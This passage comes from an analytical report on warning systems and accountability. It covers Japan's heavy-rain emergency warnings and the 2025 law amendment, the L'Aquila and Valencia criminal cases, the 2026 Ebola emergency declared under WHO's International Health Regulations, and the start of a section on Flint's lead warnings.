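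The agency held press conferences on 5 and 6 July and said it might issue emergency warnings. When it issued them, their timing relative to evacuation advice and to the damage varied greatly between places.

Hiroshima city's emergency warning came at 7:40 p.m. on 6 July. Judging by the timeline in the Meteorological Agency's review, the city seems to have advised evacuation at 2:17 that afternoon and issued its stronger evacuation instruction at 6:03. At 7:05, 35 minutes before the emergency warning, someone reported a landslide that buried and killed two women.

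In Mabi, a district of Kurashiki in Okayama, the emergency warning came first. It was also issued at about 7:40 p.m., but the city did not advise the whole district to evacuate until 10 p.m., according to a timeline in 中央防災会議's *平成30年７月豪雨における課題・実態* (2018). The Oda River began to flow over its embankment at 11:45 p.m. The emergency warning had come four hours earlier, but it was for heavy rain. The agency did not issue emergency warnings for river floods at the time, and the flood killed people in Mabi, not the rain itself.

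In Uwajima, Ehime Prefecture, many landslides struck at about 7 a.m. on 7 July. The emergency warning came at 5:50 the next morning, nearly 23 hours later.

The agency also compared the places it had warned with the places where disasters happened. The table converts its provisional figures into the two measures used earlier, counted by municipality.

| | Ordinary warning | Emergency warning |
|---|---|---|
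| Landslides: probability of detection | 98% | 39% |
| Landslides: false alarm ratio | 72% | 47% |
| Flood damage: probability of detection | 95% | 22% |
| Flood damage: false alarm ratio | 72% | 27% |

The agency designed its ordinary warnings to miss few disasters and its emergency warnings to be right more often, and the figures are consistent with that. But the figures don't account for timing, so a municipality like Uwajima counts as a hit. Even on this generous count, 61% of the municipalities that had landslides never received an emergency warning for them. Residents who waited for an emergency warning before leaving would often not have received one.

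In a survey of residents by a Shizuoka University professor, more than 80% knew that the agency had issued an emergency warning, but about half did not understand it correctly, and people tended to think it less serious than it was. NHK asked 310 victims of the disaster in the three worst-hit prefectures what information they had used in deciding to evacuate. Only 3.8% named the emergency warning, while 46% named nothing in particular. A third left because conditions around them were getting worse, and almost another third because of calls from firefighters, police, neighbours or relatives.

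At the peak, about 8.6 million people were under evacuation advice or instructions, and local governments could confirm only about 0.5% of them in shelters. The shelter figure leaves out people who went to relatives' homes or moved upstairs. When Hiroshima surveyed residents of its danger zones, 22% said they had evacuated in some form.

Some municipalities also learned only afterwards that people should already have left before an emergency warning is issued. Okayama Prefecture had set up its disaster headquarters three hours before its emergency warning. Yet the chairman of its review committee thought the biggest problem was that nobody had recognised what the prefecture should do in such severe rain, according to the prefecture's draft paper, *平成３０年７月豪雨災害における課題と今後の対策の方向性について*.

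The agency's online map of landslide risk gave better information but was easy to overlook. It had turned its darkest colour before 46 of the 47 fatal landslides whose time is known. Officials had to keep checking the map themselves, and some told the agency that they had been too busy. Others had seen the dark colour so often without a landslide that they hesitated to act on it. In Imabari, officials did not see a clear rise in danger until after nightfall. They judged it unsafe to send people outside, so they had volunteer firefighters patrol instead of advising a general evacuation, and a landslide struck in the morning.

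The 2013 duties cover the delivery of warnings, which mostly worked. Of the 480 municipalities that answered the agency's survey, 97% had checked its warnings and advisories. The weaker points, which the Act doesn't regulate, were the meaning of the warnings and the decisions that followed them.

### Numbered levels and the 2025 amendment

In December 2018 the working group proposed that all disaster information use five numbered levels, each tied to an action for residents to take. Japan adopted the levels, but the names of the agency's warnings did not match them. Until 2026, an emergency warning for heavy rain corresponded to Level 5, but emergency and ordinary warnings for a storm surge both corresponded to Level 4, according to 気象庁's *気象業務法改正について* (2026).

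In May 2026 the agency added alert-level numbers to the names of its alerts for floods, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges. A Level 3 warning now prompts municipalities to tell elderly and other vulnerable people to leave, and a new Level 4 "danger warning" prompts them to tell everyone in dangerous places to leave. A Level 5 emergency warning means that a disaster may already have happened and that people should take emergency action to stay alive. Jiji Press' *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System* gave the starting date as 28 May, a day before the amended Act took effect.

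That amendment, promulgated in December 2025, created the flood emergency warning that Mabi had lacked. The agency had not offered one before because it could not predict river floods accurately enough. A river can keep rising after the rain has eased. In 2019, after the agency downgraded a heavy-rain emergency warning near the Chikuma River in Nagano, residents went home, were cut off by the flood and needed rescue, according to the land ministry's outline of the amendment, *気象業務法及び水防法の一部を改正する法律*.

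The amendment also requires river managers to report when they see that an overflow is imminent, and the minister and governors to give the agency the river data it requests. Foreign forecasting companies must appoint a representative in Japan, and the agency may publish the names of those who break the law. Being named may deter an overseas app company more than a fine of 500,000 yen.

The amended Act still recognises only two legal grades, warnings and emergency warnings. A Level 4 danger warning therefore appears to fall under the rules for ordinary warnings, which require the prefecture and the mayor only to make efforts to pass it on. They are strictly required to pass on warnings only from Level 5, when everyone should already have left.

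## L'Aquila and Valencia: criminal cases over failures to warn

The Japanese Act sets no penalty for an official who fails to pass on a warning, but in Italy and Spain such an official can be prosecuted under the ordinary criminal law on causing death by negligence. An Italian judge sentenced seven people to prison in 2012 over what they had told the people of L'Aquila before an earthquake, though higher courts later cleared six of them. A Spanish judge is investigating two former officials over the late alert during the Valencia floods of October 2024.

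### The meeting of 31 March 2009

From December 2008, a swarm of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in the central Italian region of Abruzzo. The tremors frightened people, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large earthquake. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called the Major Risks Commission, a committee of experts that advises the government, to a meeting in the city.

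His department announced that the commission would give the public all the information scientists had about the tremors. But in a wiretapped phone call the day before the meeting, Bertolaso told Daniela Stati, the regional councillor for civil protection, that it would "shut up any imbecile" at once and calm people's worries, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

Shortly before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview. He said scientists had told him that "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*. The idea was that small tremors release energy that might otherwise produce a large earthquake. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* notes that at least two television stations and a newspaper reported his remarks the next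 morning as if the experts had made them.

The experts were more guarded. They thought a strong shock like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but said they could not absolutely rule it out. At the end of the meeting, Stati thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the population. Officials then reassured the public at a press conference.

At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people. Relatives of many victims later said that the remark about the discharge of energy had persuaded the victims they were safe.

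### What the prosecutor charged

The prosecutor charged De Bernardinis and six experts with negligent homicide and injury. Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012) reproduces the charge, which alleged that the seven had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and had given "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information to the Civil Protection Department, Stati, the mayor and the public. The prosecutor claimed that 37 of the dead and five injured people had stayed indoors solely because of this conduct.

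The prosecutor did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake, but parts of the charge were weak. It presented the statement that no prediction has a scientific basis as "the exact opposite" of the statement that earthquakes cannot be predicted, but the two agree. It also attributed De Bernardinis's remark about the discharge of energy to all seven defendants, although he had made it before the meeting.

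### Three rulings

In October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven experts and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he treated the public's reassurance as an effect of the experts' conduct, not as part of it. On this reasoning, an expert who had reassured nobody could still be guilty if his assessment was too shallow.

In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years. The judges accepted that official reassurances had led some victims to stay indoors, but they blamed De Bernardinis alone for this, Cartlidge (2015) reported in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*. The judges found that he had been negligent in what he told the television journalist, and that the experts were not responsible for what was said about the discharge of energy because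 they had never discussed it at their meeting. The court convicted him over 13 of the 29 deaths then at issue and cleared him over the other 16, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

The judges also rejected the prosecutor's attempt to prove guilt by showing that the defendants had broken their legal duties as commission members. The judges found these duties too vague for that purpose and held that the right standard was the science of the time. A loosely worded duty is therefore a poor basis for punishment too.

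The court concluded that, by the science of the time, there was no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk of a major earthquake. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist who later sat on the commission, told Cartlidge that this was scientifically false. In his view, 99 swarms out of 100 lead to nothing, but a swarm is still an important warning sign. Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance would probably not justify emptying a city for weeks, but it could easily justify a less disruptive precaution, such as sleeping outdoors after a strong tremor. Officials could have told the public both that a large earthquake was unlikely and that old precautions were still worth taking.

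On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. The court published its reasons in March 2016. Bertolaso, whom prosecutors had pursued separately, was also acquitted that year (AGI, 2016).

The Court of Cassation separated the assessment of risk from its communication. Domenico Notaro, writing in Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, explains that the court did not want to bind experts to a fixed procedure, which it compared to a straitjacket. It also held that experts need not assume the worst imaginable scenario. An earlier ruling, on a 1998 landslide in Sarno, had required officials to assume it, but the court objected that such a rule would make risk assessment pointless,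 because the answer would always be the same.

The court judged De Bernardinis by the standard of a careful, senior civil protection official speaking to the public. By that standard, he should have foreseen from the repeated tremors and the area's history of earthquakes that people might come to harm if they became less cautious.

Notaro objects that if the experts could not foresee the earthquake, an official who was not a seismologist could hardly have done so. He also doubts that anyone can reliably prove how a broadcast changed a particular person's behaviour. The second objection is stronger. De Bernardinis did not need to foresee an earthquake to know he had no basis for saying there was no danger, since the experts had not yet met. But courts have struggled to decide how his words affected individuals. In a later civil case, judges attributed the deaths of seven students to the students'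 own "incautious conduct" and ordered their families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*.

### Did the trial punish science?

A Nature editorial called the 2012 L'Aquila verdict "perverse" and reported that some scientists already feared a chilling effect on people who advise on public risks, according to Motherboard. Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* reports that international bodies also said the threat of litigation could deter scientists from advising governments.

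Others thought the trial was about careless reassurance. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, a paper on Billi's judgment, tells scientists that the court did not convict their colleagues for failing to "predict the unpredictable". The text of the charge supports this reading. The commission had met to inform the public, and its members heard Stati explain how she would use their statements.

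The second reading fits the final result better, since the only person punished was the official who had told the public there was no danger. But the scientists' fear was reasonable while the 2012 verdict stood, because Billi had also convicted experts for the quality of their assessment. The courts took three years to settle that those experts were innocent.

### Valencia, 29 October 2024

The Valencia case concerns an alert that came too late. Floods from torrential rain killed 233 people in the province, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026), and the judge was still examining six more deaths in October 2026. The State Meteorological Agency (AEMET) had issued a red warning, its highest level, on the morning of the flood.

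| Time on 29 October | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | AEMET issues its red warning |
| About 5 p.m. | Emergency calls are at their heaviest |
| 7:10 p.m. | Officials at the regional coordination centre discuss a phone alert |
| 7:45 p.m. | Salomé Pradas hands over a handwritten text for the alert |
| 8:11 p.m. | The first alert reaches mobile phones |

The emergency line received 19,821 calls that day, according to Onda Cero's *Macrocausa de la DANA* (2026). The times of 7:10 and 7:45 come from Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior. She told a committee of the Spanish Congress that a video shows the first discussion and that a technician remembers receiving the text, as Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana unirá a la causa la transcripción* (2026) reported. By her account, 61 minutes passed between the discussion and the alert.

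By 8:11, the Poyo ravine had already overflowed and flooded streets, garages and ground floors. The message advised people to avoid travelling. An earlier draft, which the judge obtained in December 2025, would have ordered them to stay inside, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026). The chief of staff to Carlos Mazón, the region's president, had asked Pradas not to order people to stay indoors.

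### Forecasting and alerting

AEMET, a national agency, was responsible for warning of dangerous weather. The regional government, the Generalitat, was responsible for managing the emergency and alerting the population by phone. The Júcar river basin authority monitored the rivers, and its account of that day conflicts with the Generalitat's, according to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026).

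There are good reasons for this division. A meteorologist can forecast the rain but may not know which roads are open or whether people are safer upstairs or in a shelter. Emergency managers know more about that and have to deal with the consequences of a needless order. But the division can also require several decisions before a correct forecast reaches the people it concerns. In Valencia, the phone alert had to wait for regional officials to agree to it and settle its wording, whereas in Texas the forecast office's own flash flood warnings went straight to phones.

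Some local officials did not wait to warn residents. The head of La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia, testified that he issued a public notice after the red warning, and the town hall of Sedaví sent messages to residents through its own channel. People still died in La Torre, and the judge considers their deaths clear evidence of negligence in how the emergency was managed, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026).

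### The Valencia investigation

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in the town of Catarroja, has led the investigation since January 2025. Pradas and her deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso, are under investigation for negligent homicide and injury. By late October 2026, Ruiz had heard 690 people and extended the investigation to 30 April 2027. She wrote that month that the two could have prevented deaths if they had carried out their duties. No court has tried either of them. Pradas maintains that she has always given the same account of the day.

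The case depends partly on what Spanish lawyers call the position of guarantor. In general, a person who fails to act commits homicide only if the law made that person responsible for preventing the harm. How legislation divides emergency responsibilities therefore affects who can be prosecuted.

In February 2026, Ruiz asked the regional high court to investigate Mazón, who is outside her jurisdiction because he is a member of the regional parliament. She argued that his "voluntary exclusion" from the emergency had decisively affected the deaths. The high court refused in March. It found that he was not a guarantor and accused her of relying on "mere conjecture", El Español reported. Mazón denies responsibility. *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that in November Ruiz also declined to open a speculative investigation of local mayors, because they were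 not guarantors either. But she is examining a failed meeting that the Generalitat had called to warn of the risk at the Forata dam.

The guarantor rule protects people from prosecution for failing to do a job that was not theirs. It can also give senior politicians a reason to stay out of the response, because a minister who takes charge of it takes on the legal risk.

The high court also doubted that the late alert had caused the deaths, and Ruiz will have to establish a link between the delay and each victim's death. An alert at 7:10 could not have saved someone who had drowned at 7. The appeal court in L'Aquila faced a similar problem when it divided the 29 deaths into two groups. Under this kind of law, the punishment for a late warning depends heavily on luck, because an equally slow official commits no homicide if nobody dies.

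### Whether liability improves warnings

The blame rule described earlier predicts that prosecuting officials for misses will make them warn more often, perhaps too often. That prediction assumes that officials must either warn or stay silent, and that silence is riskier for them. But an outside expert can also refuse to advise. De Bernardinis was convicted for something he said, so a cautious adviser may decide to say as little as possible.

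There is little evidence on what officials and experts actually do. Scolobig (2015), in *The dark side of risk and crisis communication*, argues from several cases that avoiding personal liability can become a practitioner's main aim and conflict with other aims. This is plausible, but the paper does not show how often this happens or whether it leads to more or fewer warnings. The scientists who predicted a chilling effect in 2012 were describing what they feared, and they had an interest in the outcome. A better test would compare the alerts that Italian officials issued before and after the verdict, as researchers did with American tornado warnings before and after 2011.

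Valencia provides a little evidence against relying on prosecution. Negligent homicide was already a crime in Spain in October 2024, but the threat of prosecution did not produce a timely alert. One failure cannot show how often the same threat has prompted timely alerts elsewhere, but it suggests that officials in a confused meeting may not be thinking about a court case years later.

Notaro would rely less on homicide law and more on administrative penalties for breaking defined rules, whether or not anyone dies. The rules could, for example, require experts to record their method, the information they used and how far the science was disputed. This would avoid the need to prove what caused each death. It would also protect an expert whose careful assessment turned out badly, because the record would show what they knew at the time. But an expert could complete the paperwork and still give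 poor advice.

### The state's duty to protect life

A court can also hold a state liable without finding any individual guilty. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the mudslides that struck Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, in July 2000. The authorities knew that the town was exposed and that its defences needed repair, but they did not repair them or set up a working system to warn residents. The court held that Russia had breached the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found a second breach because Russia had not adequately investigated who was responsible.

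The Convention also binds Italy and Spain, so their governments have a duty to protect people from foreseeable threats to life, which can include warning them, even where no statute requires a warning. Because the duty falls on the state, the victims' claim does not depend on which agency had the forecast and which controlled the alert. But the duty has no numerical trigger or deadline, and the residents of Tyrnauz waited almost eight years for the judgment.

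## The World Health Organization: declaring an international health emergency

The European Convention requires a state to protect the lives of people within its jurisdiction. The International Health Regulations also require states to warn one another. Each government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, about outbreaks that might spread abroad. WHO's head, the Director-General, must then decide whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, a formal alert to the world. The Regulations bind 197 states but set no penalty for a state that fails to report an outbreak.

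### From a list of diseases to a set of questions

WHO's member states adopted the first version of these rules in 1951 and gave them their present name in 1969. The rules originally covered a short list of diseases. Under the 1969 system, governments had to notify WHO of cholera, plague, yellow fever and smallpox, and WHO distributed the news in a weekly bulletin, according to a talk by David Heymann of Chatham House, a London think tank, summarised in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*. The list was easy to apply, but it left out many new diseases that were emerging.

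WHO's members began revising the rules in the 1990s and finished after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The new Regulations took effect in June 2007. They define disease as any illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so the definition can cover illness from a chemical leak as well as from a virus.

### What a state must report

Under Article 6, each state must assess events on its territory by answering four questions in Annex 2, which the Regulations call the decision instrument. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. If fewer than two are, the next step in the flowchart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* is to reassess the event when more information arrives. *Global Public Health Security* explains that a state must also report a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild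 virus, influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS, whatever the circumstances. Annex 2 therefore uses a short list for a few diseases that are already widely feared and requires judgement for the rest.

A 2026 outbreak shows how these questions can be answered. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a district in Ituri Province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus. The answers below are illustrative and use these facts and the figures in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

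| Question in Annex 2 | On 5 May | By 16 May |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes: high mortality, four health workers dead | Yes: 80 suspected deaths |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody could identify the illness | Yes: unusual clusters of deaths in several districts |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Uncertain | Yes: two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda |
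| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Uncertain | Probably: WHO advised against them the next day |

Based on these answers, the outbreak met the test on 5 May, ten days before anyone identified the virus. If the rule had required a diagnosis, the duty would not have begun until 15 May.

Under the fourth question in Annex 2, a government's expectation that other countries will close their borders counts as a reason to report, even though it also gives the government a strong motive to keep quiet.

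### The deadline and when it starts

Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment but sets no time limit for the assessment itself. Annex 1 requires every state to build the capacity to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours.

To close this gap, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed requiring states to finish their assessment within 48 hours of the relevant information reaching the national office that deals with WHO. Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). Added to the existing 24-hour deadline, this would have set an outer limit of 72 hours. The text that states adopted in 2024 left out the 48-hour limit, so a government can still postpone the 24-hour deadline by continuing to assess. Critics could say that the government lacked the capacity Annex 1 requires, but that is harder to prove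 than a missed deadline.

A government cannot report an outbreak it does not know about, so Annex 1 also requires states to be able to detect unusual numbers of illnesses and deaths throughout their territory and to staff their national response around the clock. They had five years to build these capacities and could ask for extensions. On 20 May, during the 2026 outbreak, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said he expected the number of cases to keep rising because the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it (WHO, 2026). Ituri was at war, and fighting had recently driven more than 100,000 people from their homes.

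### Why a government might hide an outbreak

Other countries may turn away travellers and refuse exports from a country that correctly reports an outbreak, whereas a weather agency does not normally suffer for issuing a correct warning. Heymann said that under the older rules some governments did not report infections because they wanted to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies.

An invented example shows how this distorts the decision. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country 100 million in lost trade and tourism. If the outbreak goes unreported and grows, the country will lose 400 million and the rest of the world 3,600 million, all of which an early report would prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, the world as a whole is better off with a report when the probability of growth exceeds 100/4,000, or 2.5%. But the country bears the whole cost of reporting and only a tenth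 of the loss from silence, so a government that considers only its own country will wait until the probability exceeds 100/400, or 25%.

Confidentiality reduces the harm a state risks by reporting an outbreak. Article 11 generally bars WHO from sharing a state's notification with other governments until, for example, the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO confirms international spread, or the country cannot contain the outbreak itself. WHO may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. These limits may leave the country's neighbours less time to prepare.

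The Regulations also limit what other countries may do in response. Article 43 lets a state take stricter measures than WHO recommends, unless a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available and would protect people equally well. If such measures refuse entry to travellers or goods, or delay them by more than 24 hours, the state must send WHO its health reasons within 48 hours. This is close to an act-or-explain rule. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot order it to lift the restriction.

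### Reports from other sources

The Regulations also make it harder for a government to hide a health threat by staying silent. Under the 1969 system, WHO waited for governments to notify it. Article 9 now allows it to consider reports from any other source, which could include a newspaper, a laboratory or an aid group. WHO must ask the government concerned to verify the report, and the government must reply within 24 hours with whatever public health information it has. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

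WHO can also learn of a risk from other governments. As far as practicable, each state must tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk abroad that has led to imported or exported cases. Uganda would therefore have been expected to report the infected travellers in Kampala even if the Congolese government had said nothing.

Suppose that in the invented example there is an 80% chance that somebody else will reveal the outbreak and that the same restrictions will follow. Silence then saves the country only 20 million on average, so the country is better off reporting once the probability that the outbreak will grow exceeds 20/400, or 5%. If the chance that somebody else will reveal it is 90%, the threshold falls to 2.5%, the same as for the world as a whole. Good outside information can align a government's interests with everyone else's without any fine. It works less well at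 the start of an outbreak, when a few doctors may be the only people who know and a government may think it can contain both the disease and the news.

Governments that report can also expect some help, because WHO must offer to work with them. By 20 May 2026, Tedros had approved $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund for the Ebola response. That helps an outbreak team, but it is much less than a country could lose through a trade ban.

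The Regulations do little to enforce the duty. States are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or mediation, and can be taken to arbitration only if they have agreed to it. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all the states to help with implementation, but its founding article describes it as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". The United States and the European Union had wanted a body more focused on compliance.

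### The Director-General's decision

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a public health emergency of international concern as "an extraordinary event" that poses "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and could "potentially require a coordinated international response".

The definition gives no number of cases or countries and no probability of spread, so the WHO cannot apply it by taking a measurement, as a weather agency can with a wind-speed threshold. "Extraordinary" suggests a high threshold, while "potentially" suggests a low one.

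Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider five things:

- information from the affected states
- the four questions in Annex 2
- the advice of an emergency committee
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

For each event, the Director-General chooses an emergency committee from a standing roster of experts. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The committee gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

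Giving the decision to one person makes it clear who is responsible and means that a split committee cannot prevent a declaration. The Director-General must also send the committee's views to all states along with the decision, so an official who ignores good advice will have to answer for it. The main disadvantage is that the decision depends heavily on one person's judgement and willingness to offend a government. Under Article 12, the Director-General "shall determine" whether an event is an emergency, which creates a duty to decide but sets no deadline.

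The affected state can influence a declaration but can't veto it. A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way must consult the state. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General takes the matter to the committee and then decides. WHO's budget is a subtler source of pressure, because governments provide much of the money and any of them could have the next outbreak. In May 2026, Switzerland's health minister told WHO's annual assembly that the budget had fallen by about 21%, or nearly a billion dollars, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). The United States, which had announced that it was leaving, owed about $260 million. These figures don't show that money has influenced a declaration, but a body that may have to embarrass governments is safer when no single government can do it serious financial harm.

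### The record from 2009 to 2024

doc.surf's *International Health Regulations* lists eight emergencies that Directors-General declared between 2009 and 2024: H1N1 influenza, polio, Ebola in West Africa, Zika, Ebola in the Kivu region of the Congo, COVID-19, and mpox twice.

The Director-General made the first declaration on 25 April 2009, after a single meeting of the H1N1 committee that day, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. In 2012 and 2013, some people expected a declaration for MERS, a newly discovered coronavirus, but WHO decided that it did not qualify. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* describes the next two declarations, one for polio in May, after a committee had assessed the evidence in April, and one for Ebola in West Africa. The polio declaration shows that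 even a very old disease can count as "extraordinary". WHO made it because wild virus had begun to spread across borders again.

During the Kivu epidemic of 2018–19, committees declined more than once to support a declaration, and the Director-General waited until one did. In 2022, he declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus. The Regulations allow both decisions, because they require him to consider the committee's advice but not to follow it. This makes declarations hard to predict, since a government cannot tell in advance how much the committee's doubts will count.

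For COVID-19, a committee of 15 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and again on 30 January, when its advice led to a declaration. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, describes these meetings in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. She writes that one purpose of the declaration was to alarm countries with weak public health systems so that they would prepare promptly. Those countries did not receive that alarm in the week between the meetings. There was no milder alert under the Regulations, because an event either is an emergency of international concern or is not.

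The cost-loss rule suggests why an all-or-nothing alert tends to come late. A declaration can bring severe restrictions on the affected country, so a committee will want strong evidence before it recommends one. Telling hospitals to check their supplies is much less disruptive, so it is justified at a much lower probability of an emergency. If that advice also depends on the declaration, hospitals won't get it until the evidence is strong enough to justify risking the restrictions.

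### The amendments of 2024

After COVID-19, states had a chance to change this. The United States proposed a broad set of amendments in January 2022, and governments later made more than 300 submissions. One proposal would have created an "early action alert" for events that were not yet emergencies but needed WHO's recommendations. States rejected it and instead added a level above the existing emergency.

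The new level is called a pandemic emergency. The event must already be an emergency of international concern and must involve a disease that spreads between people or other hosts. It must also meet four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
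- it requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society

The words "high risk" let the Director-General act on a forecast, before hospitals are full. But the Director-General can declare this level only with or after an ordinary declaration, so it does not make the first alert any earlier. Japan's parliament similarly added a grade above the ordinary warning in 2013, and many residents then received the higher warning too late or not at all.

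The resolution in the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* also asks the Director-General to develop a method of assessing risk to guide emergency declarations, and to review it regularly with member states. A published method would make it easier to compare decisions, though the Director-General would still make the final judgement.

WHO's members adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Unusually, an amendment to the Regulations binds every state that does not reject it in time. Most states had ten months from the official notice of 19 September 2024 to reject the amendments, which took effect for them on 19 September 2025. This method avoids the years that governments can take to ratify a treaty, but governments that need more time, or have changed their minds, can opt out.

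Eleven countries rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and may withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mainly the fear that the amendments would interfere with national sovereignty. In June 2024, the US State Department had said that the amendments maintained "full respect for sovereignty of individual states", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

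These eleven states must still report outbreaks because the earlier version of the Regulations continues to bind them. But they have not accepted the pandemic emergency as a level of alert, so it is unclear what declaring one would require of them.

### Ebola in 2026

Tedros declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an emergency on 17 May 2026, two days after the laboratory identified the virus. He had consulted the health ministers of the Congo and Uganda, but no committee had met. He said it was the first time a Director-General had made a declaration before convening one.

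The Regulations are unclear about whether the Director-General can declare an emergency before the committee meets. Under Article 12, if he and the affected states agree that there is an emergency, he shall then seek the committee's views on what to recommend. This order suggests that the committee can meet after the declaration. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider in reaching his decision, which implies that it must meet first. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so the question had no practical consequences, but it would matter if a future committee disagreed after governments had already closed their borders.

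In his statement, he gave reasons for each part of the definition. He called the event extraordinary partly because so much about it was unknown. Ituri had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. The virus also had no approved vaccine or treatment. It had already spread internationally, with two confirmed cases in Kampala that had no apparent link to each other. The event met the third part of the definition because countries would have to coordinate their surveillance and response.

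Tedros treated the missing information as a reason to act, though an official can easily treat it as a reason to wait. Case counts over the next few days supported his decision. By 20 May, the Congo had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones. Acting quickly did produce one error, but the argument for declaring an emergency didn't depend on it. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. Further tests were negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day.

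Tedros also decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk as high in the affected countries and the region but low worldwide, and the committee agreed.

When it made the declaration, WHO advised against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, arguing that such measures hamper the response and push people towards unofficial crossings where nobody checks them. The committee's formal recommendations followed on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The Regulations define all such recommendations as "non-binding advice", so governments could ignore them. Uganda took a precaution of its own and postponed its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

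By late August, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, but the committee considered the epidemic's rapid growth in the Congo "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Both governments had received the alert on the same day, but Uganda had begun with two known cases in its capital and the Congo with hundreds of suspected cases in a war zone, so the difference in their outcomes is weak evidence of the warning's quality. In November, after another committee meeting, WHO (2026) called for better security and faster research.

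## Lead in US drinking water: a numerical limit and a 24-hour deadline

An American water utility decides whether to warn about lead mostly by counting test results, whereas WHO's Director-General has to judge whether an outbreak is "extraordinary". If more than a tenth of the utility's tap samples are over a fixed limit, it must warn its customers within 24 hours. If it doesn't, the duty can pass to the federal government. Congress created this duty in 2016, after state and federal officials had gone months without warning the people of Flint, Michigan, that their water could contain lead.

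### What the EPA knew about Flint

In April 2014, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating its own water from the Flint River. A financial manager appointed by the governor made the change to save money, according to Michigan Public's *Flint water crisis lawsuits against EPA* (2025). Detroit's water had contained an additive that lined the pipes and limited how much lead dissolved from them. Flint did not use such an additive, so lead began to leach into the water of a system with nearly 100,000 customers.

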